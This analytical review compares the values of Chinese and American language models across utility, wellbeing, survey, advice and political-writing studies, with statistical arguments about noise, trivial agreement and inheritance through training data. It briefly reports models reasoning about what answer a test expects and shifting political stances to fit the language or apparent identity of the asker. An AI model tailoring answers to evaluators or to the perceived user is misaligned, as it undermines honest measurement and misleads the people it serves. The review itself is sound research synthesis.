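The dashboard's prompts are in English, which may especially affect the countries board. *Model Audit* put 828 politically sensitive questions about the leaders, countries and institutions of six nations to nine commercial models in both English and Chinese. A judge decided which of a model's two answers was more favorable to its subject. All nine models, which were DeepSeek V3.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro and seven American models, were more favorable to China's leaders and institutions in Chinese. Switching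 from English to Chinese therefore shifts the Chinese and American models' answers in the same direction, though the models could differ considerably in how favorable they are in English. DeepSeek seems to favor China, but *Do language models favor their home countries?* found that it also rates some Western leaders highly.

### Pleasant and unpleasant conversations

Researchers can also compare Chinese and American models by having them rank conversations, without asking about any nation or social group. *AI Wellbeing* (2026), a Center for AI Safety study led by Richard Ren, measures what it calls functional wellbeing in 56 models. The term refers to behaving as if some experiences were good for the model and others bad, whether or not the model is conscious.

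In the main test, the researchers gave a model the transcripts of two conversations, formatted as if it had taken part in them, and asked which one had made it happier or less sad. They fitted a Thurstonian model to the answers, as in the 2025 study. Separately, they asked the model to rate from 1 to 7 how happy a single conversation had made it. They also estimated a zero point between good and bad experiences.

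| Type of conversation | Average wellbeing score |
|---|---|
| Positive personal reflection | +2.30 |
| Intellectual or creative work | +1.32 |
| Coding and debugging | +0.70 |
| Tedious tasks | −0.33 |
| User makes violent threats | −1.33 |
| User in crisis | −1.34 |
| User tries to get around the model's safety rules | −1.63 |

Larger models had more coherent preferences between conversations, and *AI Wellbeing* reports that the different measures of wellbeing agreed more as models grew. The comparison is between measures of the same model, so it doesn't show whether the utilities of different models converge.

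Less noise would be enough to produce the trend. Under the standard assumptions about random error, the measured correlation between two measures is

measured correlation = true correlation × √(reliability₁ × reliability₂)

where reliability is the share of the variation in a measure that is not noise. If the true correlation is 0.8 and both reliabilities are 0.5, the measured correlation is 0.4. If both reliabilities rise to 0.9, it rises to 0.72, although the underlying relationship hasn't changed.

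The most specific result for a Chinese model concerns Qwen2.5 72B. The researchers optimized short texts to be as attractive as possible to a model in forced choices, and called them euphorics. The one for Qwen describes sunlight through leaves, freshly baked bread, soft grass under bare feet and the company of friends. Nothing about it is distinctively Chinese, and most of it describes physical pleasures that a language model can't have. It reads like human writing about contentment. The published example for Llama 3.3 70B is a text that it especially disliked, so the two examples don't show whether Qwen and Llama like the same things.

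The study's public index includes no Chinese models. Its eight models come from xAI, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and each model's score is the share of its conversations that were not confidently negative. The Center for AI Safety found a substantial spread even among these American models, with the larger model in each family less happy than the smaller one. Its *New Research on AI Wellbeing* reports that, of the frontier models, Grok 4.20 scored highest and Gemini 3.1 Pro lowest. Such an index wouldn't be enough to define a cluster, because two models could both score 70% with different conversations counted toward that share.

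The philosopher Iwan Williams doubts that such tests identify pleasure and pain, arguing in *Do bots feel bad?* (2026) that they don't adequately separate valence (how pleasant or unpleasant a state is) from preferences, value judgments, beliefs about what somebody would feel, or role-play. The comparisons and the ratings had an average correlation of 0.47 across 42 models, so they shared only about 22% of their variation. Both also use verbal questions about happiness, which a model could answer by working out how a kind assistant ought to feel.

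The low score for users in crisis is hard to interpret. It is almost the same as the score for violent threats, but a caring person would call the two kinds of conversation sad for very different reasons. The score may reflect that something bad has happened to the user, without implying that the conversation was bad for the model.

The Center for AI Safety has some evidence beyond the models' answers. In 12 models with downloadable weights, probes trained on internal activations predicted choices with 82.9% accuracy, compared with 84.6% for utilities fitted directly to the choices. Williams accepts that this and two similar studies, including one that trained Qwen3 4B to navigate a maze, found internal states that affect or accompany behavior, but thinks those states could have a different role from valence. For example, a model working out how its character should feel would also need activations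 that track the answer. If Qwen and Claude had the same favorite conversations, that might only be because they play similar assistant characters.

### Whether there is one cluster

The American models don't form a single cluster that Chinese models could join. Grok 4 Fast is far from the rest on race, the Claude models rank groups that GPT-5 treats as equal, and GPT-5 Mini differs from GPT-5. DeepSeek V3.1 is well inside the group around GPT-5 on race and probably on sex. It differs slightly from that group on religion and is far from every American model on native-born Americans and immigrants. Kimi K2's placement near GPT-5 is based on one blogger's overall judgment. DeepSeek is probably more favorable to China than American models are when they answer in English, but its refusals make the size of the difference uncertain.

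These departures are compatible with the close overall similarity that Mazeika and colleagues reported between Qwen2.5 72B and the strongest American models. Two models could have identical utilities for 500 outcomes, except that one reverses the utilities of 20 outcomes about immigration. If those 20 have the same average and spread as the full list, the correlation between the two models' utilities is still (480 − 20)/500, or 0.92.

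Exchange-rate experiments make such disagreements much more visible because they concentrate on groups that Americans argue about and turn fairly small differences in utility into large ratios. Two models could therefore look nearly identical in a broad comparison and far apart in an exchange-rate chart, even if both results are correct.

Models can also change groups from one version to the next. GPT-4o was closest to the Claude models, but its successor, GPT-5, groups with DeepSeek and Kimi. The Chinese models Arctotherium tested date from 2025. DeepSeek and Moonshot have since released V4 Pro and Kimi K3, whose preferences may have shifted just as much.

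## Whether country or developer better predicts a model's values

In the exchange-rate experiments, GPT-5 grouped with DeepSeek and Kimi, while Claude formed its own group, so country of origin may be a poor way to sort models. If models differ more between developers than between countries, measuring Qwen's values would be little help in predicting Kimi's.

One way to set out the problem is to treat a model's score on some value as a sum:

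score = average of all models + country + developer + version + noise

Suppose Alibaba's and Google's models average 60 out of 100 for valuing loyalty, and DeepSeek's and OpenAI's average 40. Chinese and American models then both average 50, so knowing a model's country doesn't help predict its score, but knowing its developer does. Separating the effects of country, developer and individual model requires several developers from each country and several models from each developer. Researchers have rarely had enough of both, so most studies estimate one of these effects without separating the other two.

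The studies that compare countries and developers mostly use rankings, questionnaires and written scenarios, and don't fit utility functions. They are therefore an independent check on the utility results, because any agreement can't be a product of the fitting.

### General values

The simplest test is *Divergence or Fusion?*, a workshop paper from AAAI 2026 in which Ma, Tong and colleagues compared how 11 Chinese and 9 American models rank 25 values. The values fall into five groups of five: practical (such as efficiency), epistemic (accuracy), protective (preventing harm), social (empathy) and personal (emotional expression). Chinese and American models did not differ significantly in the mean rank they gave the values in any group. The models generally ranked protective and epistemic values first and personal ones last. Grouping the models by the similarity of their rankings produced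 four clusters that mixed Chinese and American models.

This is weaker evidence of sameness than it sounds. With 11 models in one group and 9 in the other, a standard test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 1.3 standard deviations, so it could miss a fairly large national difference. Many of the values, such as accuracy, are also ones that any company would want in an assistant. Ma and colleagues conclude that training and alignment choices shape values and country of origin doesn't, but clusters that mix countries show only that country isn't decisive. Showing that developers' choices matter would take further evidence, such as whether models from the same developer fall in the same cluster.

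Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, compared ten Chinese and ten American models with people from both countries. They used the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which has 36 statements about matters such as loyalty and purity, and 19 items from the World Values Survey, which ask how justifiable actions such as divorce and euthanasia are. About 1,000 people had answered the questionnaire and about 5,000 the survey items, roughly half of them Chinese and half American. The researchers standardized each person's and each model's answers to remove any general tendency to give high or low ratings, then computed cosine similarities (which here are ordinary correlations).

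The models answered more like Americans than like Chinese people, wherever they were developed. On the World Values Survey, their similarity was about 0.30 higher to American respondents than to Chinese ones, and this gap was only about 0.03 smaller for Chinese models. On the moral questionnaire, the gap was about 0.18, with no detectable difference between Chinese and American models.

In a second analysis, the researchers also varied the language of the questions and ran every model with a prompt that called it Chinese, one that called it American and one that gave no nationality. They estimated how much a model's similarity to a group of people rises when each of these matches the people's country:

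| What matches the respondents' country | Moral questionnaire | World Values Survey |
|---|---|---|
| The model's developer | 0.004 | 0.008 |
| The language of the questions | 0.017 | 0.042 |
| The nationality given in the prompt | 0.014 | 0.038 |

All six effects are statistically significant, mostly because there were thousands of respondents. An effect of 0.004 on a correlation has no practical importance.

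The models' lean toward American answers comes from a few topics. On the moral questionnaire, models and Americans gave high ratings to statements about caring for others, while Chinese respondents gave them average ratings. Dropping those statements closed about a third of the gap. On the survey, Chinese respondents found homosexuality and casual sex less justifiable than Americans and models did, and corporal punishment more justifiable. Chinese models rated homosexuality as slightly more justifiable than American models did, the reverse of the difference between the two countries' respondents.

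The moral questionnaire does not distinguish the two nationalities very well. The average Chinese answers were slightly more similar to individual Americans' answers than to individual Chinese people's. The survey separates the two groups properly, so its result deserves more weight, although the first survey analysis excluded five of the 20 models because they refused to judge some of the actions. Haslett and colleagues did not estimate the effect of the developer. Their results show that country matters little on these questions, but the developer may also matter little.

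Models can agree even more closely when they give advice. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) turned 3,000 Reddit posts into 15,000 questions. Each question offered four actions, and each action represented one of ten basic values, such as security or benevolence. They counted how often five American and five Chinese models, each from a different company, chose each value. The resulting profiles correlated at 0.99 to 1.00 for every pair of models.

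Some of this agreement probably comes from the answer options. In one example, a separated parent learns that the other parent will introduce their three-year-old son to a new partner without discussing it first. The upset parent can insist on being consulted in future, propose a meeting to revisit their agreement, focus on the boy's enjoyment of the day, or invoke family traditions. Most people giving advice would suggest the meeting. The average American participant's profile also correlated at 0.99 with the average model's, so models can agree almost perfectly on this test without sharing anything unusual.

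Individual people seemed to disagree far more, with correlations from −0.79 to 0.98, but the comparison exaggerates the difference because people's profiles contain much more noise. Each person answered about 107 scenarios, in which any one value came up about 43 times. For most of the models, each value came up 6,000 times in every version of the prompt. The models were less uniform on a standard questionnaire about the same ten values. Most pairs had correlations above 0.85, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the outlier, with an average of 0.70.

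### Developers and versions

Even among American models, values differ by developer. For *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) wrote over 300,000 requests that set two reasonable values against each other, and gave them to 12 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. In one request, a user wants a paragraph promising the board that moving to the cloud will definitely halve IT costs, with no caveats. The researchers selected requests on which the models disagreed strongly, had Claude 4 Opus name the values that set each answer apart from the others, and sorted these values into 26 categories.

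In many categories of values, models from the same company resembled one another. Claude models more often expressed ethical responsibility, OpenAI's models more often expressed efficiency and technical excellence, and Gemini and Grok more often expressed emotional depth. Other categories showed no pattern by company, including business effectiveness, which some models expressed 4.5 times as often as others.

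GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 appear both in this study and in Huang and colleagues' advice scenarios, where their profiles were almost identical. Both results can be right, because an average over thousands of everyday problems hides disagreements about a few, and Zhang and colleagues looked for those few. Their method therefore doesn't measure how large developer differences are in ordinary use. The study included more than one model only from Anthropic and OpenAI, so it didn't test consistency within the other two companies. It also had no Chinese models to compare the differences with.

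In June 2026, The Economist placed 25 models, including American and Chinese models, on a map based on the World Values Survey. One axis runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from concern with survival to self-expression. The investor Tunguz reports in *AI Worldviews* (2026) that most of the models were in the self-expression half but far apart. The American GPT-4o was almost in the same place as the Chinese DeepSeek R1, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite was next to Qwen 3.6 Flash. DeepSeek R1 and DeepSeek V4 Flash were at opposite ends of the traditional–secular axis, and Grok was away from the other models.

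Tunguz attributes the close matches between models to shared training data and similar human raters, and the distance between the two DeepSeek models to different post-training. These explanations are plausible, but the map can't confirm them. The map does suggest that a model's developer doesn't predict its values much better than its country does. R1 and V4 Flash come from different generations, and a company can change its data, methods and aims between generations.

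Positions on such maps are also less precise than they look. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, asked 12 models the ten survey questions behind the map and varied the tone of the prompt between neutral, friendly and combative. Two models refused too many questions to place. Of the other ten, Mistral 7B moved the most, by 2.4 units, which is comparable to the distance between real countries. For each model and question, the researchers also computed

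noise ratio = (σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_models

The ratio adds the spread of answers when only chance varies to the spread when the prompt's wording varies, then divides the sum by the spread between models. It was above 1 in 49 of 117 cases, including six of GPT-4o's ten questions. A high ratio can mean that a model answers erratically or that all the models give nearly the same answer. In either case, the question can't reliably distinguish one model from another.

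The published coordinates make it possible to compare country and developer directly. GPT-4o is 0.5 units from Yi-6B, a Chinese model, and 3.1 units from GPT-4o mini. Qwen2.5 7B is 0.8 units from GPT-4o and 4.8 from Qwen2.5 3B. On average, two models from the same developer are 3.3 units apart and two from different developers are 3.2 apart, so the developer predicts nothing here. (There are only four same-developer pairs, three of them among Qwen models.)

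Country predicts a model's values no better than developer does. The four Chinese models are on average about two units more secular than the five American ones, but the averages are nearly equal without the two smallest Qwen models. Size is a better predictor, since the three smallest models, two from Alibaba and one from Google, are also the three most secular. This may be because very small models answer survey questions badly.

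### Politics and war

Country matters more when the questions concern international politics. For *Hawkish AI?*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, gave models over 400 crisis scenarios and asked what a state should do. DeepSeek-V3 recommended more escalation than GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet, as Alibaba's Qwen2 had in an earlier round.

However, Gemini 1.5 Pro and the small Llama 3.1 8B were about as hawkish as the two Chinese models. If four of these six models are hawkish, two picked at random will both be hawkish 40% of the time, so the fact that both Chinese models were hawkish is little evidence of a national trait. DeepSeek did not stand out in the three other areas of foreign policy that CSIS tested. All the models, including DeepSeek, gave more hawkish advice to the United States, Britain and France than to Russia and China, so they did not favor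 their own countries.

Lim and Röttger (2026), in *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, found a clearer national difference without using forced choices. They had two American and two Chinese models write things like letters, novel plots and report outlines about 60 political issues, with 36,000 prompts per model. Another model then classified each text as for, against or neutral towards the issue. Subtracting the percentage of texts that leaned against from the percentage that leaned in favor gives these scores:

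| Model | Issues about China, in English | Issues about China, in Chinese | Issues about the US, in English | Issues about the US, in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | −22 | +13 | +12 | +19 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −28 | −11 | +3 | +8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −18 | +23 | −6 | −14 |
| Qwen3 | −14 | +28 | −6 | −16 |

Favoring an issue doesn't always mean favoring the country, since the American list includes closer ties between China and Russia against the United States. Still, each Chinese model is more positive than each American model in both columns about China, and more negative in both columns about the US. DeepSeek and Qwen are never more than about five points apart, while GPT-4o mini and Llama differ by 24 points on Chinese issues in Chinese.

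With two companies per country, this could be due to which companies the researchers happened to choose. *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026) makes that less likely. For the benchmarking company Vals AI, Ozerov asked 25 recent models hundreds of sensitive questions about China and scored how far the answers agreed with official Chinese positions or favored government authority. The published chart appears to list the models from most to least pro-China. If so, the Chinese model is the more pro-China one in 106 of the 110 possible pairings of a Chinese model with an American one. The ten Chinese models come from nine companies, so no single developer can account for this result.

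Chinese content regulations give companies an obvious reason to resemble one another on these topics and not on others, but their effects vary. Asked whether China violates human rights, GLM-5.3 Flash, a Chinese model, answered yes and listed the evidence. Xiaomi's MiMo V2.6 Pro ranks below three American models in the chart. Post-training by others has also made some versions of Qwen lean less towards China, although Ozerov found that the original lean can still show.

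Haslett and colleagues' surveys, Huang and colleagues' advice scenarios, the CSIS crisis scenarios and Lim and Röttger's writing tasks all included DeepSeek-V3. It gave almost the same advice about families and careers as the American models did, but wrote about American policy quite differently. Since the same model appears in all four studies, differences in model age don't explain why politics gives such different results from the general questionnaires. The type of question seems to matter most. Knowing that a model is Chinese helps predict what it will write about Taiwan, but is almost no help in predicting how it ranks honesty and kindness.

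When Ozerov forced models to answer yes or no, the results sometimes changed substantially, and models more often reasoned about what answer the test expected. Chinese models also typically leaned less towards China when they ran inside software for coding agents. Differences between countries' models in chat may therefore be larger or smaller in other uses.

### Asking in Chinese

For general values, the language of the question has a small effect on models' answers, but often a larger one than the developer's country. In Haslett and colleagues' second analysis, matching the language raised similarity to respondents four to five times as much as matching the developer's country did. Even when the models answered in Chinese, their answers were still far from those of Chinese respondents, with a gap of 0.30 on the World Values Survey.

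Huang and colleagues gave their ten models a validated Chinese translation of the values questionnaire but did not translate the advice scenarios. Each model's English and Chinese profiles correlated at 0.954 or higher, which is higher than Gemini's average correlation with the other models.

One might expect Chinese to matter more for values that the Chinese state promotes. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Values, Different Languages?*, tested twelve of these, including patriotism, harmony and the rule of law. They took topics from the People's Daily newspaper and had a DeepSeek model write dilemmas in which one action upholds the value and the other sacrifices it, often for personal gain. Models then rated how well the first action matched their own choice. The average scores, apparently out of 100, were:

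| Model | Chinese | English | Japanese | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 89.0 | 93.7 | 90.2 | 89.6 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 89.0 | 89.0 | 91.8 | 87.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.5 | 88.5 | 87.0 | 81.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 63.6 | 88.1 | 79.6 | 91.4 |

Neither Qwen model supported these values more in Chinese than in English, and Qwen3 supported them less. In Chinese, both scored only 1.5 points above Llama. Language had the biggest effect on Mistral, which scored 24.5 points lower in Chinese than in English and 27.8 points lower than in Russian. But Mistral 7B was trained mainly on English text, so its low score in Chinese may only reflect poor comprehension of the dilemmas. If Mistral is excluded, switching the language changes the score about as much as switching the model.

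The dilemmas are a weak test of distinctively Chinese values, since people in most countries would say they prefer integrity to personal gain. Stated support was also much higher than support in choices. When Qwen3 8B had to pick one of the two actions, it picked the one that upheld the value with an average probability of about 62% in each of the four languages.

Political questions are much more sensitive to language. Lim and Röttger compared the effects of language and origin using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of percentages are:

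JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ log(qᵢ/mᵢ)

Here pᵢ and qᵢ are the shares of texts that take stance i in the two sets, and mᵢ is the average of the two. The divergence is zero if the shares are identical. Changing the language produced a mean divergence of 0.0663, about a fifth more than the 0.0559 produced by changing the country of origin. Language had the larger effect on many issues about China, while country of origin had the larger effect on most issues about the United States.

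On Chinese issues, GPT-4o mini writing in Chinese was much more positive than DeepSeek writing in English (+13 versus −18). A researcher who tested each model in its developer's main language would therefore attribute the difference between models to nationality, when it comes largely from the language of the prompt.

Ozerov found the same effect in newer models. Most of them, including American ones, gave answers more favorable to China in simplified Chinese than in English, Russian or Spanish, and the differences were much larger in Chinese models. Answers in traditional Chinese, used mainly in Taiwan and Hong Kong, were slightly less favorable than those in simplified Chinese, used in mainland China. This suggests that models use the language as evidence of who is asking. Consistent with this, telling a model that a US company was using it generally made its answers to the same questions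 less favorable to China.

English-only comparisons may therefore make Chinese and American models look more alike than they are. On issues about China, the two Chinese models in Lim and Röttger's study scored on average about 9 points higher than the two American models in English and about 24 points higher in Chinese. Mazeika and colleagues' translation check covered only American models, so it couldn't have revealed such a pattern. Fitting utilities to Qwen's and DeepSeek's choices in both languages would show whether the pattern extends to preferences between outcomes.

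## Whether the pattern favours convergence or inheritance

Independent convergence and inheritance both assume that models' values actually grow more alike as the models improve. The comparisons so far don't quite establish this, because weaker models give noisier answers, which also lowers their measured similarity.

### How much of the rise could be noise

As with the two measures of wellbeing, noise multiplies the true correlation between two models' utilities by √(reliability₁ × reliability₂). Suppose every pair of models has a true correlation of 0.8, whatever their size. The observed correlation will be 0.24 for two weak models with reliabilities of 0.3, 0.43 for a weak model and a strong one with a reliability of 0.95, and 0.76 for two strong models. A grid of these numbers, ordered by capability, would look much like the one in which Mazeika and colleagues found utility convergence.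 Noise could also produce the pattern in their chart of the spread between models. If each model's utilities have a variance of 1, the expected variance between models for a given outcome is 1 − r, so the standard deviation would fall from about 0.87 for weak models to 0.49 for strong ones with no change in what any model prefers.

The distances in Takemoto's scaling study have a similar weakness. If a model has exactly human judgments but answers at random half the time, each of its nine effects will be half the human size, which puts it some way from the human average. It will move closer as it becomes less random. (A model with stronger effects than people's would do the opposite.)

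Researchers can correct for noise by measuring each model twice. They would divide a model's answers into two halves, fit utilities to each half, and correlate the results. Each half contains only half the data, so this correlation understates the reliability of the full set. The Spearman–Brown formula, which Li and Ni (2026) use in *Measured or Real?*, adjusts for that:

reliability of K measurements = Kρ / (1 + (K − 1)ρ)

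Here ρ is the reliability of a single measurement. If the two halves correlate at 0.6, the full set has a reliability of 1.2/1.6, or 0.75. Dividing the observed correlation between two models by √(reliability₁ × reliability₂) then gives an estimate of their true correlation.

When researchers divide the answers into halves, each half should contain different pairs, and ideally different wordings. The 2025 design gives about 717 answers for each outcome, 20 for each of about 36 pairs. Chance alone would typically shift an outcome's win rate by less than two percentage points, which could obscure preferences only in a model that has almost none. But a weak model may also react to something irrelevant in a particular pair, such as which description is longer, in all 20 answers. If such reactions typically shift a pair's result by 30 points, they shift the average over 36 pairs by about five.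 Putting ten of each pair's answers in each half would not reveal this, because both halves would contain the same reactions. Li and Ni similarly treat wordings and option orders as repeated measurements. They found that one wording with one option order measured the difficulty of test questions with a reliability of at most 0.65, whichever model they used.

No comparison of fitted utilities between Chinese and American models seems to have made this correction. Mazeika and colleagues refitted the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini at different temperatures (a setting that controls how random the answers are) and got correlations above 0.99, so there is little noise to correct in those two models. They did not run this check on the smallest Qwen and Llama models, where noise should matter most.

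*LLMs Contain Multitudes* provides an indirect estimate of reliability for a somewhat larger model, Llama 3.1 8B. It compared five deployment contexts, such as writing a news article or a Reddit post. Between contexts, outcomes moved an average of 2.7 places in Llama 3.1 8B's ranking and 1.5 places in Llama 3.3 70B's. But a smaller share of the 8B model's moves were statistically significant (12%, compared with 17%), as one would expect if its utilities were noisier. They can't have been very noisy, though, because the model's rankings of outcomes within a category had an average correlation of 0.93 across contexts. That would be very unlikely if the rankings' reliability were much lower than 0.93.

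The models in that study could reason before answering, which may have reduced the noise. Noise still probably explains more of the low similarity among models below 8B than of the later rise. In the 2025 study, the spread between models kept falling almost linearly up to the highest scores, so noise is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

A model's reliability can't safely be inferred from its size. When Nguyen and Ahmad changed the tone of their prompts, Qwen2.5 3B moved at most 0.11 units on the cultural map, while the larger Mistral 7B moved 2.4.

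In related studies, researchers have corrected for noise, sometimes with large effects. *From Five Dimensions to Many* (2025) compares how psychological scales correlate in people's answers and in language models' answers. The models' apparent exaggeration of the human pattern largely disappears after a correction for noise in the human data. *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) also corrects only the human side, on the grounds that a language model has no equivalent of a person's measurement error. *The One-Word Census* (2026), which compares one-word answers from 105 models, reports a noise floor within each model as a reference point.

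*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) comes closest to the method needed to test for utility convergence. It compares small models' internal representations of truth and divides each pair's agreement by the maximum their reliabilities allow, which is 0.85 for reliabilities of 0.80 and 0.90. It also found that using the same sample of sentences for both models raised their agreement slightly, by 0.035 for one Gemma and Llama pair. Shared quirks of wording could likewise make two models' utilities look more alike than they are, and dividing by that maximum wouldn't correct for this.

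The correction is also risky when a reliability is low, because small errors in a small denominator have large effects. If two models have an observed correlation of 0.24 and both have a true reliability of 0.3, the correct answer is 0.8, but estimating both reliabilities as 0.2 gives 1.2, and estimating them as 0.4 gives 0.6. Li and Ni applied the correction to two scores of how difficult images are for a neural network, and it gave impossible correlations (above 1 or below −1) for 70 of 100 types of image. They recommend correcting only when both reliabilities are clearly above zero, and then dividing by the upper ends of their confidence intervals. It may be impossible to tell how closely the preferences of a model as small as Qwen2.5 0.5B match GPT-4o's.

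### How much agreement is trivial

Two models can also agree for uninteresting reasons. Any competent reader ranks a free kayak above an asteroid strike, so similarity could rise simply because larger models understand the descriptions better. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) deals with the same problem in exams. Two models that each get 90% of the answers right will agree on at least 81% of questions even if their mistakes are unrelated. It therefore measures agreement beyond chance:

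(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If the two models actually agree on 90% of questions and the expected figure is 81%, the adjusted score is only 0.47.

Preferences have no answer key, but a simple model shows how large the problem could be. Let s be the share of the variation in each model's utilities that comes from obvious differences, which every competent reader recognizes. If the models' remaining, contested utilities have a correlation of c, the overall correlation is

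r = s + (1 − s)c

When s = 0.8, two models whose preferences on contested outcomes are uncorrelated (c = 0) still have an overall correlation of 0.8, and two that tend to take opposite sides on those outcomes (c = −0.5) have an overall correlation of 0.7.

In the 2025 study, the simulated Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez had a correlation of 0.98, while the simulated Sanders and Trump had one of 0.13. On the same outcomes, a correlation of 0.9 between Qwen and GPT-4o would be closer to that of the political allies, and one of 0.3 would be closer to that of the opponents. The correlation of 0.13 also limits s, the share of the variation that obvious differences account for. Since c can't be below −1, r can't be below 2s − 1, so s is at most about 57%.

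It isn't clear which outcomes these correlations cover. The political experiment used 150 policy proposals, but in the example prompt printed with the correlations, the simulated Joe Biden has to choose between saving OpenAI's model weights and saving a child from terminal illness. If the correlations cover the general list, outcomes involving kayaks and asteroids inflate similarity less than one might fear, but if they cover only policies, they aren't evidence about the general list.

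The yardstick has other limits. Llama 3.3 70B simulated all the politicians, so they share its factual beliefs and its reactions to wording. Two separate models with identical politics would therefore probably score below 0.98. Llama may also exaggerate how much Sanders and Trump disagree. The published grid has no printed values, so placing Qwen and GPT-4o on this scale would require refitting their utilities.

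Human answers to the same questions would be a better baseline. In their study of highlighting, Nakayashiki and Watanabe compared agreement between models with agreement between readers. A similar comparison for utilities would show whether Qwen and GPT-4o agree more than two people do.

*LLMs Contain Multitudes* shows that a high overall correlation can hide a lot of disagreement, even within one model. The ranking of all 50 outcomes had an average correlation of 0.96 across contexts, but Qwen3's lowest correlation within a domain was 0.42, for outcomes about human lives. If one model's ranking of whose lives matter most can vary this much, the rankings of two models with a high overall similarity could differ at least as much.

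Exchange rates varied even more with context. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the five contexts was about 2.5 times the lowest, and for a tenth of pairs it was at least 22 times the lowest. DeepSeek V3.1 and GPT-5 differed by a factor of about 16 in how they valued immigrants relative to native-born Americans. That gap is well above the typical effect of context, but context alone can produce one as large.

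### What each explanation predicts

The resemblance between Chinese and American models could also be a measurement artefact, meaning that it comes from how researchers ask the questions or analyze the answers, not from the models' values. This explanation often predicts the same results as convergence and inheritance.

| Observation | Independent convergence | Inheritance | Measurement artefact |
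|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese models' place in the cluster | Inside, if they are as capable as the American models | Inside, if they learned from similar data | Inside, if most of the questions are easy |
| Trend with capability | Similarity rises even between models with unrelated training data | Similarity rises only where models share sources | Similarity rises with coherence, and the trend disappears after correction |
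| Contested outcomes | Capable models come to agree on these too | Models agree where their sources agree | Agreement is low, or changes with the wording |
| Departures on questions about China | Shrink as models become more capable | Persist where training data or rules differ | Depend on language, wording and refusals |
| Similarity to a known teacher model | No greater than to other models of equal ability | Greater than to other models of equal ability | Disappears when the question format changes |

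The evidence on contested outcomes fits poorly with a strong version of independent convergence. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Grok 4 Fast were all capable models of the same period, yet they valued racial groups very differently. A weaker version, in which capable models converge only on questions that depend heavily on facts, avoids this problem.

The way Chinese models differ from others on China also fits inheritance better than convergence. The recent Chinese models in Ozerov's study came from nine companies, yet they leaned more towards official Chinese positions than nearly all the American models did. However, a company could train a model to follow official positions whatever values the model would otherwise have reached. A better test would be whether, among Chinese models that face the same rules, the more capable ones lean less towards official positions.

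Comparing a Chinese model with its alleged teacher could be more informative. Kimi K2 was near GPT-5, not Claude, even though Anthropic alleges that Moonshot copied Claude's outputs. This is slight evidence against Claude being the main source of Kimi's values, but Moonshot may have collected those outputs after it trained K2. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B would be a clearer test, because DeepSeek has said that R1 was its teacher. If inheritance through outputs is strong, the distilled model's utilities should be closer to R1's than to those of other models of its size.

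### Why a place in the cluster is weak evidence

Evidence favours one explanation over another only if it is more likely under the first than under the second. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that an ordinary Chinese model has a 0.90 chance of landing in the American cluster under independent convergence and a 0.85 chance under inheritance. That result is only 1.06 times as likely under convergence, so someone who began with even odds should raise their probability of independent convergence only from 50% to 51%.

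A Chinese model trained without any Western model's outputs might have a 0.7 chance of landing in the cluster under independent convergence but only a 0.2 chance under inheritance. If it landed there, the ratio of 3.5 would raise the probability of independent convergence from 50% to 78%. It would take about 22 ordinary models to provide as much evidence, and their results would have to be independent of one another. The results for several sizes of Qwen are not.

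Because this model avoids Western outputs, it could help rule out distillation as the cause, but it would still have learned from human writing, much of which was also used to train American models. If inheritance works mainly through shared web text, the model's chance of falling in the cluster might be 0.6 instead of 0.2, and the ratio would drop to about 1.2. Ruling out shared text would require a model trained on different text.

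A Chinese model outside the cluster would be somewhat better evidence. With the first set of numbers, the chance of a model being outside it is 0.10 under convergence and 0.15 under inheritance, which favours inheritance by 1.5 to 1. With the second set, the chances are 0.3 and 0.8, which favours inheritance by about 2.7 to 1.

### Experiments that change the training data

Researchers can train such a model themselves by changing the data. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) started with pre-trained models that were not yet assistants (Llama 3 at 3B and 8B, and Qwen3 at 4B and 8B). They trained all four on the same example answers, saved copies during training, and asked each copy 550 questions on subjects such as immigration and abortion. GPT-4o then classified the copies' answers as supportive, neutral or opposed.

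On immigration, training on WildChat, a dataset of real conversations with ChatGPT, made both the 3B Llama and the 4B Qwen model largely neutral, while training on the Alpaca dataset made both more supportive. The neutral share of the Llama model's answers rose by 38 percentage points with WildChat and by one point with Alpaca. With WildChat, that share was already close to its peak after 9% of the training.

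This is strong evidence that a Chinese model can get its stances from American models' answers, and that an American model can get much the same stances from them. It also complicates the inheritance view, because both sets of answers came from OpenAI's models yet shifted the models' stances in different directions. Learning from American outputs therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will end up in any particular cluster.

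Bhatia and colleagues also trained models on GPT-4's ratings in UltraFeedback. This generally changed the models' stances less, because the preferred and rejected answers tended to express similar values. On climate change, however, one training method raised the share of supportive answers by 27 percentage points. Copying GPT-4's ratings may therefore transfer fewer values than copying an OpenAI model's answers.

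Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, controlled the opinions in the data more precisely. They kept only survey questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, have different majority answers, so trivial agreement could not inflate the results. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and OLMo 2 7B on eleven mixtures of answers, in which the share matching the first group ranged from 0% to 100%. Excluding answers that matched neither party, the eleven Llama models trained on the two parties' answers gave the Democrats' answer between 0% and 99% of the time. All eleven had the same pre-training, so neither pre-training nor the capability it gave them fixed their politics.

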